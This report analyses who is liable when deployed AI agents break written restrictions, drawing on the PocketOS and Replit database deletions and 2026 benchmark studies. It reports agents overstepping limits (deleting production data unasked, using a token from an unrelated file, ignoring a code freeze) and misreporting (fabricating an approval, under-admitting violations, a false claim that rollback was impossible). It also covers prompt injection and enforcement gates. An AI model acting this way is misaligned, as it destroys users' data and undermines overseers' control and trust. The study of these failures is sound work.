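# Who is liable when a deployed AI agent breaks its stated restrictions

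## Agents, stated restrictions and the parties to a loss

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. Agents write and run code, send email, fill in web forms and manage cloud servers, often with a person approving few of the steps. Businesses that use agents usually want to limit what they do, and the easiest way is to add an instruction such as "never delete data without asking" to the text that the model reads before it starts work. Nothing outside the model enforces that instruction. If the agent deletes the data anyway, somebody loses money, and several companies were involved, including the one that trained the model, the one that built the agent around it, the one that ran the service where the data was stored, and the one that put the agent to work.

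Few American legal rules specifically address AI agents that break their stated restrictions. A court would mostly apply older doctrines on defective products, careless conduct, inadequate warnings and responsibility for the acts of others. Much would then depend on whether the restriction was a rule the model read or a limit that software applied, a distinction that news coverage tends to blur.

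### How a written rule reaches the model

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program whose language model chooses which tools to use and responds to what they return. A tool is anything the surrounding software (the "harness") can do on the model's behalf, such as running a command or calling a cloud service. An agent works in a loop, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents that write software. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next one. The model itself only produces text, so when an agent reads or changes a database, the harness does it by acting on that text.

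The model's instructions are also text. The company that builds the agent writes a system prompt, which comes at the start of every session. The business that uses the agent can add project rules in files stored with its code. The user then types the task, perhaps with limits of their own. A language model has no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend all of this each time, along with the conversation so far.

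Not every rule written for a coding agent reaches the model in every session. According to *Rules*, the documentation for the widely used coding agent Cursor, some rules are always included. Others are included only when the agent is working on a matching file, the model judges from a short description that they are relevant, or the user calls them up by name. Cursor ignores a project rule saved with the wrong file extension. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, project instructions arrive as a message after the system prompt. Anthropic warns users that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance" and that the model may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules.

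An instruction that the user typed only in conversation can also disappear when the software condenses a long session to save space. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a probable example, in which an agent called OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed the purge to the agent summarizing its history and losing her instruction to wait for approval. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent broke a rule therefore first has to prove that the rule was in the text the model received.

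A rule of this kind is a prompt-level restriction, meaning text that the model reads and that people expect it to follow. Sellers are fairly open about the risk that it won't. Cursor tells companies that use rules for compliance that "AI guidance should not be your only security control." In the *Cursor rules* thread on the company's user forum, someone who appears to be on its staff concedes that models may ignore rules or follow them only in part. Cursor's dashboard also has a setting with a confusing name, "Enforce this rule". It only stops team members from switching the rule off, and the model can still break it.

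### One deletion under five kinds of limit

An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model applies. The contrast with a stated restriction is easiest to see with one forbidden act, deleting a company's production database (the live one its customers depend on).

Suppose first that the only protection is a sentence in the prompt. The model will usually comply with it. If the model produces the deletion command anyway, the harness runs the command, and the database service accepts it and deletes the data.

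One option is to give the agent a narrow access token, a string of characters that works as a digital key. If the token permits only changes to web addresses, the cloud provider will refuse the same command. A second is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the data and no connection to the live system. The command may well succeed there, but it will destroy only the copy. A third is to have the harness compare each command with a list before running it. Claude Code does this with rules that allow, ask or deny, and it checks the deny rules first. An "ask" rule creates a confirmation gate, where the harness holds the command and shows it to a person, who can reject it.

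None of these four depends on the model's willingness to comply, but they still fail in other ways. Anthropic cautions that a rule blocking commands that begin with "git push" misses the same operation written slightly differently, and that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. So a list of blocked commands, like a written rule, covers only the forms its author thought of.

An approval gate also gives no protection while it is off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives an anonymized example in which three developers disabled approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials for production databases, and two of their agents then issued commands to delete production tables. The tables happened to be temporary and the developers wanted them gone, so nobody lost anything, and the company did not treat the event as a security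 incident.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Most of the public account of its database loss comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April 2026, before anyone had recovered the data.

The deletion happened the day before, on 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS was running Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on a routine task in its staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. The agent hit a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, set about fixing it by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from its cloud host,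 Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority over everything else in the account, including deletion.

The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs operate the service. Railway's system carried out the request with no confirmation step, in nine seconds by Crane's account. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

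PocketOS restored that old copy and continued operating. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that Railway still could not tell him, more than thirty hours after the deletion, whether recovery was possible.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had confirmed that the deleted data was recovered. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Cooper said that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the wait at two days from the deletion. The data came back "apparently in full", according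 to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

This changes the size of any claim. Crane's post describes the permanent loss of three months of records, but his customers' actual loss was about two days without those records, plus the labour of working around the gap and cleaning up afterwards.

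The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's access, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace or a project, and that this one had the broadest access available. He conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work needed. Even by his description, the narrower tokens mostly limit where a token works. Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do, and a token that could only change domains would have prevented this deletion.

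### Three ways a written restriction fails

PocketOS had rules, and its agent did something that whoever wrote them plainly did not want, but it is less clear that the agent broke a rule. When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted an instruction that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with an exception for commands the user explicitly requests. That wording covers only commands for git, a program that tracks changes to source code, and the agent deleted a storage volume through a web request to a cloud host. A human engineer would see that the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to a database, and the agent made the same argument in its explanation.

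The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, written in capital letters with a swear word, which seems to come from PocketOS's own project rules. This rule does cover what happened, if the agent was right that it had guessed. But it is close to useless as a restriction, because an agent can make a wrong assumption without recognizing it as a guess.

Researchers already describe the case differently. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) analyses the deletion as an insurance loss and states that the rules "apparently prohibited touching production." Ji and colleagues use the same event as an example of an underspecified instruction, one that leaves the operation, its target or its scope unstated. Crane's post quotes only fragments of the rules, so it cannot settle which description is right, but the fragments fit a gap in the wording better than a prohibition on touching production.

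The Replit deletion of July 2025 had no such gap, and is about as clean an example as the public record offers of an agent disobeying a clear rule. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records repeated instructions not to make any. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune reported. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable".

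The incident was also a failure to restrict the agent's access. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it offline, with the agent's development work and the live site sharing a production database, so the tests ran against live data. Current models wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions. When the researchers pointed the tests at a temporary database and changed nothing else, the models never wiped the live rows.

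In the remaining kind of failure, an attacker misleads the agent by hiding an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working. This technique, known as prompt injection, can succeed because the attacker's instruction and the company's rules both reach the model as text. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. The collection includes only reported incidents, so the proportion may not hold for those that stay private, but the typical public case resembles PocketOS more than an attack.

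Who pays depends partly on why the agent broke the restriction. If it ignored a clear instruction, that reflects badly on the companies that built it. If the wording left a gap, those companies can blame whoever wrote the rule. If the cause was a prompt injection, the attacker is also at fault, but usually nobody can find them or collect money from them.

### What the agent's "confession" proves

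Coverage of PocketOS relied heavily on the agent's written statement, which ended with a list of the principles it had violated. The statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Landymore pointed out in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies on the AI's diagnosis of itself and so is not wholly reliable. A language model asked about its mistake generates a plausible answer from its training and the conversation. Live Science noted that such systems also tend to placate the user. An angry customer who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology with reasons that may not be true.

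These statements can be badly wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he then recovered the data himself.

The PocketOS statement does have some value, because the rules it quotes can be checked against the files and the system prompt. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends keeping together the prompts, the agent's plans, its tool calls, the credentials it used and the state of the backups. Those records would be better evidence. In a lawsuit each side would demand them from the other, and the agent developer and the tool provider would hold many of them.

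### The parties

| Role | In the PocketOS case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | Anthropic | How reliably the model follows written instructions |
| Agent developer: adds tools, prompts and permissions | Cursor | The system prompt, the harness, the approval features on offer |
| Tool provider: runs the service the agent acts on | Railway | What a token can do, how fast a deletion takes effect, where backups sit |
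| Deployer: puts the agent to work | PocketOS | Project rules, credentials within the agent's reach, its own backups |
| User: gives the agent its task | Someone at PocketOS | The wording of the task |
| Injured customers | Car-rental businesses | Nothing that bore on the deletion |

One company can fill two roles. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform that held Lemkin's database. PocketOS was both deployer and user. It is also a victim and a possible defendant, because its customers lost business through a system it had set up.

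The public accounts come from parties with something at stake. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token had called an old part of the API that lacked the usual delay, which mainly blames the customer but admits the flaw. Computing reported that many users on X thought PocketOS was just as much to blame. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies that know most about the agent's behaviour.

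### What a claimant has to prove

A business can seek to recover a loss mainly through contract law or tort law. Contract law enforces promises, generally only between the parties who made them. Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a promise, so a stranger can sue. PocketOS was a customer of Cursor and Railway and could claim under their terms, though software terms commonly cap what the seller will pay. The rental companies dealt with PocketOS, so any claim they made against Railway, Cursor or Anthropic would probably have to be in tort.

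The ordinary tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove each of these points, to the standard of more likely than not:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person or company would have done.
- The breach caused the harm. The harm would not have happened without it, and the connection is not too remote or freakish for the law to recognize.
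- The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

A rental company suing Railway could argue breach by pointing out that Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion while its API gave them none. Railway would reply on causation that an agent nobody had told to delete anything used a key that PocketOS had left in a file. Each potential defendant can make a similar argument about the others.

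Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In this field it is used mainly against sellers of defective products. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the causal link and the loss, and many American courts judge a product's design or warnings by tests that reintroduce reasonableness. It is also disputed whether software counts as a product.

An AI agent is software with no legal personality or money, so it cannot be a defendant, and a court has to trace its acts to a person or company. One established way to do that is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job. Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf, and the shared word makes the analogy between an AI agent and an employee look closer than it may be. If more than one party is at fault, most states apply comparative fault and divide the loss in proportion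 to responsibility. A claimant such as PocketOS, whose own choices contributed to the loss, would recover less.

The economic loss rule is a further obstacle to claims over deleted data. Under this rule, courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law and reserve tort for injury to people and damage to property. Courts have not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property. The rental companies would find it even harder to recover, because the database belonged to PocketOS and their own harm was mostly lost business and staff hours. They could prove that everyone in the chain was careless and still recover nothing in tort.

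## How often agents break written rules, and what enforcement changes

A company that relied on a written rule will probably argue that it had no reason to expect the agent to break the rule, and that no better safeguard was practical. Researchers tested both points in 2026. Some gave agents tasks in which a rule was an obstacle and counted the violations. Others put software checks between agents and their tools, then measured how many violations still got through and how much legitimate work the checks blocked. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated workplaces.

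### The same rule from a user and in a document

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in seven fictional organizations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools. In each of its 97 scenarios, an agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. In one, a research grant payment needs two signatures and has only one. Everyone who could approve an exception is away, so the agent can comply only by doing part of the work, stopping and reporting. Code checks the tools' logs to see whether the agent touched the item the rule protected.

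Each scenario has one version in which the user states the rule and another in which the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. A third version has no rule, to test whether an agent holds back even when nothing forbids the action. The researchers ran the first two versions with and without pressure to persist. The pressure was instructions such as "don't stop until it's fully done" and up to six automated messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped early. Twelve models with publicly downloadable weights completed 13,968 runs. The table gives the average share of runs that broke the rule.

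| Where the rule was | All scenarios, no pressure | All scenarios, told to persist | Destructive actions, no pressure | Destructive actions, told to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 50.0% |

Almost none of the twelve models had rates close to these averages. Without pressure, six of them broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in at most 6.2%. With pressure, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Any argument about what a company should have expected therefore has to be based on the rate for the model that company used.

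The agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of transcripts classified by another model, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 such violations. In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B noted that an emergency payment option was only for payments the bank had returned, and then used it anyway. When the user stated the same rule, the model followed it through all six reminders.

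Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule. In a fifth of the sampled violations, the agent wrote that it assumed the tool would block a wrong action, which is a problem if the company was relying on the model to avoid such actions. Like the PocketOS "confession", these explanations are weak evidence of why the agents broke the rules, but the logs show that the agents had received them.

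An agent's own report is also a poor way to discover a violation. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely recorded that a chief financial officer had approved a regulatory filing by email, then submitted the filing and reported the approval as fact. The six models with the most violations each admitted them in at most nine of 19 or 20 sampled runs.

The project rules that businesses write for coding agents fall between the two versions. They don't come from the user, but the agent often receives them without having to look for them. Lee and colleagues did not test rules placed in a system prompt, so neither row of the table gives a rate for such rules.

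### Performance targets and long sessions

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) included closed models, which companies offer only as a service. In its 828 cases, agents trade securities, set wages and prices, and advise customers. Overall violation rates across eight models ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of 10.7%.

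Those totals include deception, discrimination and misuse of private information. The category closest to breaking a stated restriction is breaching an explicit numerical limit, such as a cap on how much of a portfolio can go into one asset. The rates in that category were 2.7% for GLM-5, 3.5% for GPT-5.4 and 54.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

None of the eight models exceeded the portfolio cap when the user explicitly asked them to. But when the agent had a target for returns and no request to exceed the cap, two models broke it in more than 90% of cases, and two others in more than 30%. A safety test made up only of improper requests would have missed these violations.

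A short trial could also have missed the violations. In a longer test of 30 periods, the researchers raised the returns target every ten periods. No model broke the cap in the first ten. Once the target exceeded what a compliant trade could return, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 0% to 100%. In a matched run where the target stayed the same, no model ever broke the cap. In a similar test with a minimum wage, however, three models, including GPT-5.4, never paid less than the legal floor.

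Agents may follow a rule less often as a session gets longer, even when the rule's text remains in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this by having agents read a policy file early in a debugging session, then asking them for a detailed report some turns later. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. In the OpenClaw email purge, by contrast, the harness had apparently dropped the instruction.

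Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions declines while compliance with positive requirements persists, and points out that most security rules are prohibitions, but the data support a narrower claim. Results for individual rules exist for only four of the twelve models, and most of the decline is in compliance with the ban on bullet points and, for Mistral, a ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other three prohibitions never fell below 87%. Two models often failed to meet the positive requirement to end each response with an audit tag. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. All eight rules concern formatting, so it is unknown whether compliance with a rule like "never delete data" would decline in the same way.

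### Why these are not accident rates

Lee and colleagues put a conflict between task and rule into every scenario that had a rule. In ordinary work, most tasks never bring the agent near a restriction. If one task in a thousand did, a 43.6% violation rate would produce about four violations in ten thousand tasks. That is rare for one small business, but it would mean several hundred incidents for a product that handles a million tasks. None of these studies measures how often conflicts arise, and the 72 incidents Wang and colleagues collected can't be used to estimate it because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

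The 43.6% also can't be assumed to hold for the best closed models, because Lee and colleagues tested none of them and used a single harness. The rate for those models could be higher or lower, because the study used prompts to create persistence and did not test models made persistent by training. Lee and colleagues cite an OpenAI incident in which agents with such training increasingly turned to out-of-bounds methods on tasks they could not solve.

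The tests show that some widely available models will often break a clear rule they have been given when it blocks the task. This is useful evidence of foreseeability, but it doesn't show how likely a given deployment was to suffer a loss.

### Putting a check in front of the tool

Two groups tested enforcement on the same simulated airline, part of a public benchmark called τ²-bench. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt and talks to a customer played by another model. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, much as Railway's API accepted the deletion at PocketOS.

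*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a way to automate writing the checks. A language model turns the written policy into candidate rules, and ordinary code repairs or discards the faulty ones. A gate then applies the surviving rules to each tool call before it runs. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claims, so the agent can't get past it by asserting that the customer agreed.

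When the policy was only in the prompt, an agent running on Gemma 4 26B broke it in 66.3% of the calls that changed something. Adding the gate cut this to 2.6%. In a simulated shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because judging the gate by its own decisions would always make it look good.

The starting figures depend heavily on whether each change needs its own yes. The policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change, and the count requires a separate one for each. If one yes can cover several announced changes, the starting rate is 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, and the gate still reduces these to 2.6% and 5.3%.

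Agents broke that confirmation rule more often than any other. It accounted for 61% of the calls the gate blocked at the airline and 84% at the shop. The rule is nearly the same as "never delete data without asking".

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand for the same airline. With the gates, the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for gpt-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, which the gates blocked in 43 of its 250 runs.

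Blocking an agent helps it succeed because a refusal gives it a reason and a chance to try something else. If a forbidden change goes through, it usually leaves the database wrong but produces no error message, and 78% of the cheaper model's failures were silent in this way. The benefit was clearest when a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents in each setup without them did so at most once.

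Yu and colleagues found a less certain benefit. The success rate on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on a single attempt, which could be chance, but the gain was statistically significant when they required success on two, three or four attempts at the same task. The success rate on shop tasks fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be chance.

Reddy and colleagues saw no gain at the shop either, which they say is because its tools already refuse many forbidden requests. Those tools evidently don't check whether the customer has said yes, which is why Yu and colleagues still found so many violations there. A tool provider's checks can make some, but not all, of a deployer's gates redundant.

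### Errors and gaps in the checks

A gate's accuracy depends on the rule it enforces. Reddy and colleagues compared every refusal with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, and the other 40 blocked changes that the correct solution required. They also built the gates to let a call through if the gate crashed, which avoids needless interruptions but leaves that call unchecked.

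Automatically written rules can also be unworkable. One candidate rule for the shop blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools it needed to do so. When Yu and colleagues switched off the code that catches such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function. Even with that code on, the system drew no rules from two of the eight sections of the airline's policy and four of the shop's twelve. Of the 40 violations that got past the shop's gate, 21 fell under two clauses that the system had not turned into rules.

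Both studies leave out comparisons that would matter in a dispute over whether a safer design was feasible. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have produced the same gain, and they wrote the gates with the test tasks in mind. Because a model plays the customer in both studies' simulations, neither study measures the annoyance at repeated confirmation requests that led the developers described earlier to switch their approvals off.

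### The legitimate work that gates stop

The share of legitimate tasks lost to enforcement varied far more in tests against prompt injection. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and compiled each policy into a gate. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many legitimate tasks the agent completed without an attack.

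| Workplace | Attacks succeeding, no gate | Attacks succeeding, with gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | Legitimate tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office email and files | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the other two are not. The main rule in these gates lets the agent act only on targets the user named, such as a payee, web address or channel. This suits banking, where users usually name the payee or have paid them before.

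A typical Slack task is to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. To do this, the agent has to follow a link it found in a message, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. The gate can't distinguish the task from the attack, so it blocks both. A business that lost five-sixths of its agent's useful work to the gate would not keep it, so for Slack this rule is hardly a practical alternative to a prompt, though a different rule might be.

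The zeros in the table also leave out some losses. In 8 of 288 banking runs under attack, the agent made the payment the attacker's message asked for but sent it to someone already in the account's history. The benchmark doesn't count this as a successful attack, and the written policy allowed it, but the customer still lost money on a payment they never requested.

### Guards that are themselves models

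When nobody has written a rule as code, a second model can read the policy and decide whether to block each call. This guard is still an enforced control because the agent can't ignore it, but the guard can misjudge a call, as the agent can.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on equal numbers of legitimate requests and requests meant to provoke a violation, such as a transfer above a set limit. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had not seen the policy, it carried out a forbidden call in 98.5% of the provocation cases. With the policy in its prompt, that rate fell to 14.8%, and the agent refused 8.8% of the legitimate requests.

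The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, as a guard. It let violations through in 8.2% of the tempting cases and blocked 7.5% of the legitimate ones. On a second set, from scenario groups not covered in training, it let violations through in 7.9% of the tempting cases and blocked 5.9% of the legitimate ones. Three other models used as guards without this training, including GPT-6-luna, missed between 10.5% and 16.6%.

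The guard judged calls from an agent that had not seen the policy, so these figures compare a guard alone with a prompt alone. A deployer would normally use both. Results on outside data were mixed. On the PolicyGuardBench benchmark, the guard missed 9.9% of violations and blocked 8.6% of compliant cases, close to its results on the researchers' own tests. On another benchmark, VIOLA, it blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 recordings that contained no violation, though the recordings averaged about 15 calls each and a single false alarm was enough for a recording to count.

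Shang and colleagues did not compare their guard with a complete set of coded checks, and they accept that such checks can be used directly where they exist. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a model that read the whole conversation before each change. Task success was similar, but the model made each session 74% longer. A smaller model that the researchers could run themselves did clearly worse than the gate.

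### Which restrictions can become code

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) illustrates the limits of enforcement with an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Software can exactly enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by adding up the amounts. It can't exactly enforce a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Checking the address against a list is simple, but deciding whether the message contains personal information takes judgement, which will sometimes be wrong. In general, according to Reddy and colleagues, a gate works only if the current records and the details of the proposed call are enough to decide whether the rule allows it.

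*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) estimates that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks, usually at low cost, by validating a tool's inputs or requiring a fixed confirmation step. It also finds that code cannot enforce requirements about tone and style of interaction. The 74% figure depends on the researchers' judgement of what code could do, and a business's hurriedly written project rules may be vaguer than a benchmark's policy.

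Applied to restrictions like those in this report, the test gives results like these:

| Written restriction | Can software decide it? | Possible enforced control |
|---|---|---|
| "Never delete data without asking" | Yes, if the check covers every route to a deletion | Confirmation gate at the service that holds the data |
| "Make no changes during the freeze" | Yes | Read-only access until the freeze ends |
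| "Never email personal data outside the company" | The recipient, yes; the content, only by judgement | List of approved addresses |
| "Never guess" | No | Limits on what a wrong guess can damage |
| "Use good judgement" | No | Limits on particular harmful actions |

The last two rows matter because software may still be able to prevent the consequences of breaking a rule that it can't enforce. At PocketOS, no program could have recognized the guess, but a token with narrower permissions would have made it harmless. However, a blunt limit also blocks the occasional deletion that somebody wants.

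Turning a rule into code can change its meaning, even when the rule looks easy to code. Under the airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", so the system that Yu and colleagues built blocked the tool that changes a booking's flights. The same tool also changes the cabin, so the gate stopped these customers from moving to a different cabin on the same flights, which another clause allowed. In the travel simulation, the gate was too permissive. The policy allowed only calendar events that the user had requested, but the gate checked only whether the user had asked for some change. One user's request to send an email met that condition, so the gate allowed an attacker's event onto the calendar.

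## Design defect: when relying on a prompt makes a product defective

If software can stop most violations of a written rule, a company that sells an agent without that software may have sold a defective product. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit shares it. A claimant can therefore argue that the seller relied on a prompt to enforce a rule that code could have enforced, and doesn't have to base the claim on a single bad decision by the model.

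One harmful act by an agent does not prove a defect, because every agent makes some mistakes. The claimant must first persuade a court that the agent is a product. Then, as Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents*, the claimant must trace the damage to a defect in that product.

### Whether an agent counts as a product

Product liability law covers products, not services. The usual definition of a product comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts don't have to follow it. Under § 19, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property.

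An agent is not tangible, and most customers pay a subscription to use one on someone else's computers, without ever receiving a copy of the model. Herbosch still expects courts to treat agents as products. Courts have not been strict about physical form in software cases, and two of the usual reasons for strict liability apply: the maker created the risk and profited from it, and an injured person would struggle to trace the fault through a chain of suppliers. But Herbosch accepts that an agent looks more like a service when its maker runs it and charges for the output.

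The leading ruling on AI software is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent long periods talking to invented characters in the app Character A.I. The company argued that the app was a service, but the court treated it as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, though not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app." The missing age checks and reporting tools were design choices, so the mother could sue over them as product defects.

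The court drew on earlier cases about ordinary apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the claimant blamed it for distracting a driver, not for any idea in it. In its 2023 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared individual functions of social media platforms to tangible property.

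This approach suits claims about agents. When an agent deletes a database, the damage comes from the command that the harness ran, not from anyone reading the model's words. The claimant objects that the harness ran the command without requiring approval. That claim is much closer to one about an app that distracts a driver than to one about a disturbing conversation.

*Garcia* is weak authority, though, because the court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, and judges at that stage assume the claimant's allegations are true. The case settled before any ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which treats whether the chatbot is a product as still an open question. The National Law Review instead reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product. The order supports the National Law Review's reading, but only for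 the design claims and only to let them proceed.

Rulings since then have not settled the point. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In February 2026 a California judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite its title, and OpenAI calls the chatbot a "software based service" in its filings. In April a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, another suit against the company, which includes a strict liability claim. That decision depended on how far the case overlapped with the state proceedings, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

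A social media case suggests that whether software counts as a product matters less than the dispute over it implies. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the trial court declined to extend California's product liability law to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In March 2026 the jury nevertheless found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features. Someone suing over an agent could likewise fail to show that the agent is a product and still claim negligent design with much the same evidence. But they could not rely on consumer expectations alone and, in California, would lose a burden-of-proof rule that favors plaintiffs.

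### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, asks a court to apply strict liability to ChatGPT and includes a count for design defect. It asserts in one sentence, without argument, that ChatGPT is a product under Florida law. But it also describes chatbots as providing "an online service", and its children's privacy claim depends on OpenAI operating one. Under *Garcia*, an app can have aspects of both a product and a service, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote those passages.

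The state argues that the chatbot is defective because ordinary consumers would not expect it to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, because its dangers outweigh its benefits, and because OpenAI could have chosen a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer version of the product.

The state's alternative design argument is weak because it isn't specific. The state suggests that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features, listened to its scientists about safety testing and kept its safety research teams. Testing and staffing are company practices, not product designs, and a proposal to leave out whatever caused the harm doesn't describe a design an engineer could build. A claimant suing over a deleted database could be far more specific by proposing software that holds every deletion until a person approves it.

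A win for Florida would therefore help such a claimant mainly on the question of whether an AI system is a product. The alleged injuries come from conversations, and the case does not address whether a prompt is an adequate way to restrict an agent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but that many of their accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta.

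### Two tests for a defective design

American courts judge designs by two main tests. Some states use one, some use the other, and some allow both.

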